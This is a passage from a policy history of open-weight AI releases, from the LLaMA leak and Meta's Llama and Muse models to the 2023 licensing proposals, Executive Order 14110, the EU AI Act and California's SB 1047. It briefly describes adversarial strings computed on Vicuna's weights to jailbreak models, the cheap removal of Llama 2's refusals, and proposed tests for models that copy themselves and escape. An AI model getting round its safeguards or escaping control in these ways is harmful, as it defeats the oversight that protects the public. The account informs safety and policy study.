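The Princeton authors were closer to the truth about the leaked model. Public investigations have not tied any major fraud or propaganda campaign to the 2023 weights, though people did misuse them. GNET (2023), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, described far-right chatbots on 4chan after the leak, and the senators mentioned people using LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. Criminals could also use other models. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold for writing fraudulent emails, whose maker had reportedly based it on a 2021 EleutherAI model.

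The senators' argument about control has held up better as the models have improved. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama for military use. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was very likely running uncensored versions of Llama 3 on its own machines rather than using Western companies' services. Its operators evidently valued a model that no company could cut them off from. Neither case shows how much the model helped, and the leak was not to blame for CopyCop's use of Llama 3, which Meta had released deliberately.

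The leak also helped safety researchers, sometimes by exposing new dangers. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna's weights to calculate strings of apparently meaningless text that made the model answer harmful requests. They could not have developed this method through an API alone, because it required access to a model's weights. But the same strings often worked on ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen. Companies and attackers both learned of a serious weakness in the companies' safeguards.

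### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2, a better model that almost anyone could download, on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. LeCun told Goldman that the demand for the leaked LLaMA had surprised the company's leaders. Developers wrote directly to Zuckerberg and others to ask for an open version, and executives held weekly calls about it through the spring. LeCun and Pineau wanted an open release. Opponents asked what would happen if someone used the model for hacking, and how Meta would charge for something it had given away. VentureBeat reported in June that a commercial release was coming despite the letter. Zuckerberg made the final decision to release the model.

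Its terms were generous, with some limits:

- Anyone could use, change and share the models free of charge, including for business.
- Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a rule aimed mainly at its largest competitors.
- Users could not train other companies' language models on Llama 2's output.
- A list of forbidden uses included crime, weapons and harassment.

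Meta did not publish the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of "open source", later accused the company of "polluting" the term. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared such critics to people who insist that only vinyl records count as good music. The initiative's complaint was correct under its definition, which forbids restrictions on who may use a program or for what purpose.

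Meta prepared this release much more carefully than LLaMA's. More than 350 people, including contractors and outside specialists, tried to make the model misbehave. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had time to test it enough, and never released it. Developers have rarely withheld weights for this reason. Meta also trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests, but testing them could not show how they would behave after someone altered them slightly. That autumn Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusals from the 13-billion version for less than $200.

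### Principle and strategy

LeCun believed in openness long before the contest with OpenAI. When Zuckerberg recruited him in 2013, LeCun first asked whether the new laboratory would publish its work, and told Zuckerberg that nobody has "a monopoly on good ideas". By 2023 he was also arguing that AI would become basic infrastructure, like the internet, and that a few American companies should not control it.

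Zuckerberg's reasons were more commercial. In a July 2024 essay he wrote that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system the way its phone apps depended on Apple and Google. He hoped that Llama would become an industry standard, so that outside developers would improve the tools Meta used itself. He also pointed out that giving Llama away did not hurt Meta's revenue as it would hurt a company that sold access to models. Meta earned its money from advertising, and its competitors would lose a source of income if good models became free.

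Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple and Google was Cerf's old objection to private gatekeepers. A month later, in an essay with Daniel Ek of Spotify, he extended the argument to government, opposing regulation of theoretical harms before they occur. The two positions are compatible, but the 700-million rule made Meta a gatekeeper for the few companies large enough to challenge it. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg, accepted open models in general but told Goldman that it was wrong "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions".

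### The retreat from open release

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing models openly if one gained a new kind of capability that made release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Zuckerberg had put Alexandr Wang, a 28-year-old start-up founder, in charge of Meta's AI work. In November 2025 LeCun announced that he was leaving.

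Wang's group produced Muse Spark, which Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called the company's most credible model yet. Meta kept the weights private. When it released version 1.3 in September 2026, it would not say whether it planned to publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

On 15 October Meta partly changed course again, a move that Chen (2026) described as a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights that could run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence had "limited commercial terms" but made the model free for many developers. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that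 the model met the release thresholds in Meta's own risk framework. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), it was the second open model in the series, after the much smaller Glimmer, and was weaker than Muse Wonder, which Meta had released three days earlier. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary and that Wang cited security and performance in explaining the company's approach.

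A company worried about misuse and a company protecting its best product would both publish the weaker model and keep the stronger one, so the October releases cannot show which motive mattered more. The longer history favours the commercial explanation, at least for Zuckerberg. Meta was most open when it was behind, lost nothing by giving models away and needed outside developers. By 2026 it was selling developers access to its models through its own API, so his 2024 argument that open release cost Meta nothing no longer applied to its best ones. LeCun's commitment to openness looks more like a principle, since he held it for a decade before Llama, but it shaped Meta's releases only while Zuckerberg agreed.

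## Proposals to license AI developers and the reaction to them, 2023

In May 2023, while Meta's executives were still debating Llama 2, the chief executive of OpenAI asked Congress to license companies like his. Under a licensing law, a developer needs a government permit before training or releasing a model. Over the next seven months, a group of researchers, two senators, President Biden and the European Union each set out rules for the most capable models. Only some of these rules included a licence, but many critics treated them all as a single plan to require government permission for AI.

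### Altman's testimony

Sam Altman appeared before the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology on 16 May. According to Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed three:

- A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
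- A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers.
- Independent experts would audit whether the model met the standards.

He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today". He also wanted lighter rules for start-ups, academic researchers and open-source developers, and said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead.

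Altman was vaguer about which AI systems should require a licence. He thought a limit on computing power would be easiest to apply, but he preferred a list of dangerous capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second would be a poor threshold, since readers in Cornell's experiments had already found GPT-2's articles credible. Altman also agreed warmly when senators compared AI systems to nuclear reactors, which nobody may build without a licence. Viewers could reasonably have concluded that he wanted licensing to cover more than his list did.

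The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines before a company offered a product to 100 million people. Under his proposal, research and releases to fewer people could continue during the review. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

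Senator Josh Hawley doubted that any agency would stay independent of the companies it supervised. He asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?", which was close to the traditional argument for remedies after harm. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade and that existing law had gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Less than four months later, Hawley backed a licensing plan.

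### The researchers' proposal

The most careful version came in July from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 contributors included academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the paper warned that not all of them endorsed all of it. It concerned "frontier" models, general-purpose models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. The paper did not count any existing model as frontier, but argued that regulators should assume the next generation might qualify.

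They gave three reasons for treating such models differently from other software. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model after release. And models spread quickly, through theft, leaks, imitation or deliberate publication, which makes safeguards easy to avoid.

The proposal had three parts. Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write safety standards. Developers would register with regulators and report what they were building. The third part was a way to make developers comply, with options ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licences. The paper described licensing as justified only for the riskiest activities, where lighter measures looked inadequate, and said that requiring it for the models of 2023 could be excessive.

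If licensing became necessary, a government could require a licence for release, as it does for medicines, or for training as well. The paper's argument for licensing training was that a thief can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally long before the public sees them. The paper compared a training licence with the special certification that experimental aircraft need in the United States before anyone may fly them.

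The suggested standards would have changed release decisions even without a licence. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it and then choose a form of release to match the risk. If the tests found no severe risk but left a lot of uncertainty, the developer might have to keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for problems for, say, twelve months. If the model could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it. Developers would publish weights only once this appeared safe enough, which reverses the habit of publishing by default. Open-source developers therefore had reason to worry about the paper, although it did not propose to license them.

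*From Principles to Rules* (2024) discussed how specific such duties should be and listed risk assessments and security measures among the things a law could require.

### The senators' framework

In September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, published a one-page framework for a law. The framework, posted on the U.S. Senate website, went further than Altman or the researchers had. It would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

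Hawley and Blumenthal's framework mentioned GPT-4, which brought an existing product under the proposed licence. Critics who said that politicians wanted to license the AI of 2023 were therefore right about the framework, though not about Altman's proposal. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, supported licences for models like GPT-4. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would first have to define what it was licensing.

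As Hawley had proposed in May, the framework would also let victims sue AI companies and have Congress make clear that Section 230's protection from lawsuits did not extend to AI. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year. A year later AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the framework as an unenacted proposal. In September 2025 the two senators tried again with a bill that, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, would require developers to submit advanced systems for tests before release. The tests would cover use as a weapon and loss of human control, and developers who did not comply would face penalties.

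### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, did not require AI developers to get a licence. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report to the government if they were training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They had to describe their training plans, say how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

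Anderljung and colleagues had given 10²⁶ operations as an example of a threshold. A leading Nvidia chip of 2023 could do about 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so a developer would need some 70 million chip-hours to reach it. Running 20,000 chips for nearly five months would be enough, and would cost perhaps $140 million. The largest version of Llama 2 had used less than one per cent as much computing, and no model known to the public in October 2023 had reached the threshold.

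Unlike a licence or an evaluation gate, a reporting duty alone cannot stop a release. A company with only this duty must tell the government about a failed test but may release the model the next day. Under a licence, an official can refuse or withdraw permission and usually has some discretion. An evaluation gate makes release depend on passing set tests, so a failed test blocks the model whatever an official thinks of the company.

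| Proposal in 2023 | Models covered | What developers would do | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Future models above a threshold | Hold a licence, pass tests, accept audits | Yes |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Future models that might threaten public safety | Follow standards, register, report | Yes, under its stricter options |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Models like GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Register and hold a licence | Yes |
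| Executive Order 14110, October | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Report plans, security and test results | No |

The order also required the Commerce Department to study models with published weights. When it asked for comments, Mozilla (2024), maker of the Firefox browser, signed a letter urging "great caution" about any rules on publishing them. In its July 2024 report, the department recommended monitoring such models and did not call for restrictions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ in SB 53, a law on AI safety disclosures signed in September 2025.

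### Who would gain from a licence

The most common objection was that licensing would protect the companies that already led the field. New competitors would lack the money and time that rich companies could spend on getting a licence. The regulator would also depend on the leading companies for expertise, so its rules would tend to resemble what those companies already did. At the hearing, Marcus warned of rules that would do little except "keep out the little players". Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the head of Anthropic of lobbying for such an outcome, which Hassabis denied.

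The researchers had anticipated the charge, listing regulatory capture and the centralisation of power among their main uncertainties. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before regulators could work for the companies they had supervised. A high threshold also exempts most newcomers, and any developer that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford compliance staff. But thresholds can fall, and the researchers warned that a regulator might gradually widen its definition of danger.

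OpenAI's conduct gave the critics some support. Eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In June, *Time* magazine reported that the company had lobbied to weaken the Act's rules for general-purpose systems. In May 2025 Altman asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his appeal two years earlier. The change could mean that the 2023 proposal was insincere, or that a company with a large lead finds regulation easier to accept than one with competitors close behind. Either way, it is a reason to judge licensing separately from its best-known sponsor, since a self-interested person can support a good rule.

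### Cheap training and concentrated power

A licence also has to be enforceable. In June, *Open-Source LLMs* (Schneier and Waldo, 2023) argued that it was too late to control the technology by regulating the large companies, because small models had become effective and anyone could experiment with them. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case against licensing that month.

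Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their plan partly relied on advanced models staying expensive. If millions of people could train one, they wrote, governments might do better to regulate use and prepare defences. They also expected a fixed computing threshold to become less effective as methods improved, and suggested lowering it over time. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V3, which matched leading closed models on many tests, although training it had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by a standard calculation, three per cent of Biden's threshold. A government that lowers its threshold to cover such models will also cover more small developers, the group that Altman wanted to spare.

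A licence could still be useful. The first model with a new ability has usually needed a very large and conspicuous data centre, even if others can reproduce it cheaply a year later. A rule for such models could give people time to prepare, which is why Howard himself argued for a pause over GPT-2.

By July 2023, however, Howard was the leading critic of licensing. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) began as a review of the researchers' paper, which thanks him for his comments. Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose device incapable of harm, any more than a manufacturer can sell a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on safe models will therefore keep the weights from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The people inside the company will still have the full model and can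 use it to build better ones. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, this small group will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to supervise them.

Howard expected others to then try to get the same power. Companies and states would spend the roughly $100 million that training a leading model cost, and criminals would use theft, bribery and blackmail. He thought enforcement would fail unless governments watched every computer, because people could train models on ordinary machines linked over the internet. He concluded that society would be safer if the many people who wanted to protect it had the same tools as the few who wanted to harm it.

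Howard identified a real gap in the proposal, a long paper that gave the centralisation of power a single paragraph. Altman had told the Senate that there were benefits in having only a few companies to watch at the frontier. But parts of Howard's case conflict. If training is so cheap and theft so easy that no rule can contain a model, a few companies will not keep their monopoly for long. Howard's answer was that the law-abiding public would lose access while criminals kept it. This is plausible for a leaked model, but much less so for one that takes 20,000 chips to train. He also overstated the proposal when he wrote that only bombing data centres and monitoring all computers could ensure the compliance it wanted. The paper proposed standards, reports and possibly licences, and acknowledged that enforcement would be imperfect.

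The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It probably does for software flaws, which a defender can find and repair. It is less clear for a new disease, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Howard suggested securing equipment instead, such as the machines that print DNA, and the researchers also wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders. Howard and the researchers disagreed over whether such measures would be enough.

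Publishing weights may also spread power less than Howard hoped. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found that companies used "open" loosely, often as marketing. People who download a model still depend on the few companies that sell computing power and can afford to train the next version.

### Regulating uses

Many critics wanted government to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. IBM took this position at the hearing. Andrew Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate each product. LeCun told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating research and development would be counterproductive, and that the debate about existential risk was premature when no system could learn as well as a cat.

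This approach has practical advantages. A hospital regulator knows what a safe diagnosis looks like, but nobody can say what makes a general-purpose model safe for every purpose. The approach also puts the duty on the company that chose to use AI for a sensitive task. Howard added that a model does nothing until someone uses it, and that training one therefore cannot be harmful in itself.

Hirono illustrated the difficulty when she told Montgomery that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Rules on use work for a bank or a hospital, which a regulator can inspect, but they barely work for an anonymous person with a downloaded model. Anderljung and colleagues accepted rules for particular industries but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks. Howard also ignored theft and leaks like LLaMA's in his point about training.

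The two approaches can coexist, and the 2023 proposals mostly assumed they would. The dispute was about the few harms that an ordinary regulator would discover too late.

### Speech and security

Lawyers also objected that if source code is speech, as the judges had held in *Bernstein*, a law requiring permission to publish it is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. EFF had represented Bernstein in that case. A developer who uploads weights with a paper could argue that both communicate research, and that the government may punish a later crime but may not require approval before publication.

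The argument is weaker for weights than for code and papers. It also covers only part of what Altman proposed, because a company that sells access to a model on its own servers does not publish the weights. A court might accept a narrow rule against releasing a demonstrably dangerous file but strike down a general requirement to get a permit before publishing models. Executive Order 14110 avoided most of this difficulty by collecting information without restricting publication.

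The best-known defence of openness, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. It eventually gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signers conceded that open models carry risks, but said that closed models do too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

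Experience with software partly supports the case for publishing models. Outsiders find faults that a company misses, as an attack discovered using Vicuna's weights showed in the summer of 2023. But finding a fault in a published model does not fix the copies already in circulation.

The statement was less hostile to regulation than its later reputation suggests. It warned against rushing into "the wrong kind of regulation" and did not mention licences. The signers acknowledged that they disagreed on how developers should release open models. They included Ng, LeCun, Narayanan and Aaron Gokaslan, who had replicated GPT-2 as a student, but also critics of the industry such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji. Mozilla itself wanted binding rules to be part of the response to AI, and described its position a week later in *A Third Way on AI* (2023).

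### The burden of proof

Most of these objections do not depend on support for permissionless innovation. A cautious person can also worry that companies will capture a licensing board, that a rule will prove unenforceable or that a few executives will have too much power. Whether openness improves security is a question of fact, and the speech argument depends on the American Constitution. Someone who prefers to regulate uses of AI can still favor strict approval in advance. Howard, for example, wanted safety checks and audits before anyone connected AI to certain sensitive infrastructure.

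The norm matters most when the evidence is unclear. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the best rules "should not impede immediate action". Howard replied that perhaps it should. He thought society had time to learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below one per cent, though that forecast has looked less reassuring each year since.

On the day of Altman's testimony, Thierer published a commentary, "Here Come the Code Cops", which warned of an "FDA for algorithms", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. He saw the licensing proposals as applying the precautionary principle to computing, a field that had developed without permits. Yet his general theory allowed strict precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harm, and the researchers wanted to regulate only models whose harms would be too serious to remedy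 afterwards. The two positions are close in principle, but they differ over how probable the harm must be and whether the developer or the regulator has to show it.

Marc Andreessen, co-author of an early web browser and co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned for the same approach. In a June 2023 essay he divided supporters of AI regulation into sincere believers and "bootleggers", executives who would profit from a cartel protected by regulation. He wanted large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all to build as fast as they could, and warned that China would otherwise dominate the technology. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October called the precautionary principle an enemy and described preventable deaths caused by slowing AI as "a form of murder".

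Thierer had also written about the unseen victims of delay, but he wanted regulators to weigh them against probable harms. Andreessen left nothing to weigh, because he counted the lives that AI might save but not the deaths it might cause. His firm also had money at stake. In December 2023 it led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and announced that it would fund political candidates who supported its view of technology.

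The manifesto's list of "patron saints" included the online pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and a founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its founders argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligence and markets are such systems, and that people should help them grow faster. Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should help. The case for permissionless innovation is more modest, since it relies on people noticing and correcting mistakes. The movement popularised opposition to AI regulation among programmers and investors, but legislators mostly heard the older arguments about competition, China and open source.

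People in these disputes still used the vocabulary of the early web. Daniel Jeffries, who had explained Stability AI's decision to hold back a version of Stable Diffusion in 2022, later wrote that big companies and activists wanted to outlaw open-source AI. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, he contrasted the open web, where anyone can publish without an intermediary, with a "filtered web" of approved models. None of the four American proposals would have outlawed open-source AI in general, though the stricter ones could have prevented the open release of some of the most capable models.

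### The European exemption

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as software for choosing job applicants. After the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for all developers of foundation models, including those who published their models under open licences. Howard warned that these duties might effectively ban open-source models.

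In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper, they argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising company to protect, Mistral, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that regulating models would favour American giants. Both men had signed the Mozilla statement, as had the serving French minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. They may well have believed the statement, but it also suited Mistral. In February 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act, Mistral launched its best model without publishing the weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft.

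The compromise of December 2023 kept rules on models but reduced them for open ones. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also give technical documentation to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence.

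The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, exceeded the Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act is not a licensing law, because developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, but the Commission can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. If the weights had already been published, such an order would stop official distribution but not the use of existing copies.

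The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines interpret the exemption for open-source models narrowly, excluding those whose licences forbid commercial use or, like Llama's, require very large companies to ask permission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. The Act gave the Commission power, from 2 August 2026, to fine developers of general-purpose models up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, the kind of regulation that IBM and Howard had recommended, but not the duties on models.

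## California's SB 1047 and the move to disclosure laws, 2024 to 2025

Congress enacted none of the licensing proposals of 2023, and the next serious attempt to regulate frontier models came from California. In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to plan and test for catastrophic harm. The legislature passed a heavily amended version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Although the final bill did not require developers to get a permit, opponents fought it almost as if it were a licensing law.

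### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million. It covered a fine-tuned version of such a model (one trained further) if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

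The bill addressed "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from crimes a model committed with little human supervision, and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

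A developer of a covered model had these main duties:

- Before training, it had to write a safety plan describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the plan, with secrets removed, and send it to the state attorney general.
- Also before training, it had to protect the model from theft and be able to stop the training and switch off every copy it controlled.
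- Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent this. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.
- From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year.
- It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release.
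- It could not silence or punish employees who reported dangers to the state.

The legislature had strengthened the protection for employees in June 2024, after OpenAI and Google staff publicly complained that they could not safely raise concerns. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) explained that existing law mainly protected people who reported illegal conduct, but a dangerous model might not break any law.

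The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The penalty was up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations, so a company that had spent $200 million on that computing could owe $20 million the first time. The penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

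Under SB 1047, the developer chose the tests and judged the results, and no official had to approve a release. The attorney general might not see the developer's risk assessment until a month after the public had the model. The bill therefore resembled an evaluation gate, but the developer decided whether its own model passed, knowing that a court might later review that decision.

### The amendments and Anthropic

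Earlier versions of the bill had been closer to what critics feared. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, described a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* attacked a version under which developers would certify before training that a model would not have "hazardous capabilities". The *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* from the R Street Institute, the think tank where Thierer worked, called this the precautionary principle, because developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models.

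Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a large influence on the final text. In July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill unless legislators changed it, mainly because it would penalize developers before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It thought a new agency with no experience of building such models could easily prescribe the wrong precautions. It wanted every large developer to write and publish its own safety plan. The state would punish lies about the plan, and a developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it.

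Wiener accepted much of this in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, lists the changes. The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, the penalty of perjury for false certificates, and fines for violations that caused neither harm nor imminent risk. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American injury law, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The amendments also set the permanent $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

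On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. It was still concerned that courts could issue orders before any harm had occurred and that the rules for auditors were vague. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, but its response was more supportive than that of any other leading developer.

### The campaign

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government, that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California (OpenAI, 2024). It said little about whether the tests or safety plans were sensible. Its preference for federal regulation was consistent with Altman's request for federal licensing fifteen months earlier. OpenAI relied on Biden's executive order as evidence that federal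 policy was under way, but Trump revoked that order five months later, and Congress did not act in time, as Anthropic had predicted.

Meta and Google also objected. According to ThePrint, Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop AI. Y Combinator, an investor that trains and funds new companies, organised a letter that about 140 AI start-ups signed. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, ran the most aggressive campaign against the bill.

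Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database had helped start the deep learning boom, was the bill's most influential academic critic. In Fortune (2024), she predicted that it would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech" more than large technology companies. She had recently founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Andrew Ng, also at Stanford, repeated his view that government should regulate applications. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he asked how a developer could swear to a list of possible harms when leading researchers disagreed about them.

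Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill, including Anna Eshoo, who had wanted federal action against Stable Diffusion two years before. In a letter after the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the whistleblower rules and public reporting but still opposed the bill. They thought tests for dangerous capabilities were too immature to support a law, that the bill addressed "speculative misuse" instead of scams and fake pornography, and that controls on the physical materials for weapons would do more good. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune (2024) reported.

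Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for computing with Yann LeCun, supported the bill. With the lawyer Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they wrote that it was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and contained no licensing regime (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Bengio (2024) also replied to Li in *Fortune*, calling the bill a light and measured first step. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training ever larger models, said in late August that California should probably pass it.

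In September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign. They said in a statement, which appeared in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Some signatories worked for companies that were lobbying against the bill, so a company's position does not reliably show what its engineers believed.

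### Jail and start-ups

The Y Combinator letter falsely claimed that the bill could put developers in prison merely for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*). At that stage, the bill required a company officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying. Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that an honest mistake about a model would not be a crime.

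Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better version of the objection on 2 August, arguing that officers would be swearing to guesses about future dangers, and that lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable one, making the documents useless. This was a reasonable criticism of the July text, but two weeks later the amendments removed the perjury clause, and the final bill created no new crime.

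Wiener was also inaccurate when he told the two investors that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". Anthropic read the same version of the bill and found that the state could seek large penalties even if no harm had occurred, and Calvin's list of amendments confirms this. The August amendments brought the bill closer to Wiener's description, though it still allowed fines for imminent threats and court orders before harm.

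The investors' claims about start-ups were mostly wrong. Andreessen Horowitz noted that many young AI companies had raised more than $100 million, but the bill concerned the cost of training a single model, and few start-ups spend all their money on that. The firm also cited three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations as a sign of how fast the law's coverage would grow. That threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model already covered by the bill, and those three models were not fine-tuned versions of anything so large. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar minimum would tend to remove models from the law's coverage over time. Start-ups could still suffer indirectly if a supplier withheld a model they wanted to use.

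### Open weights

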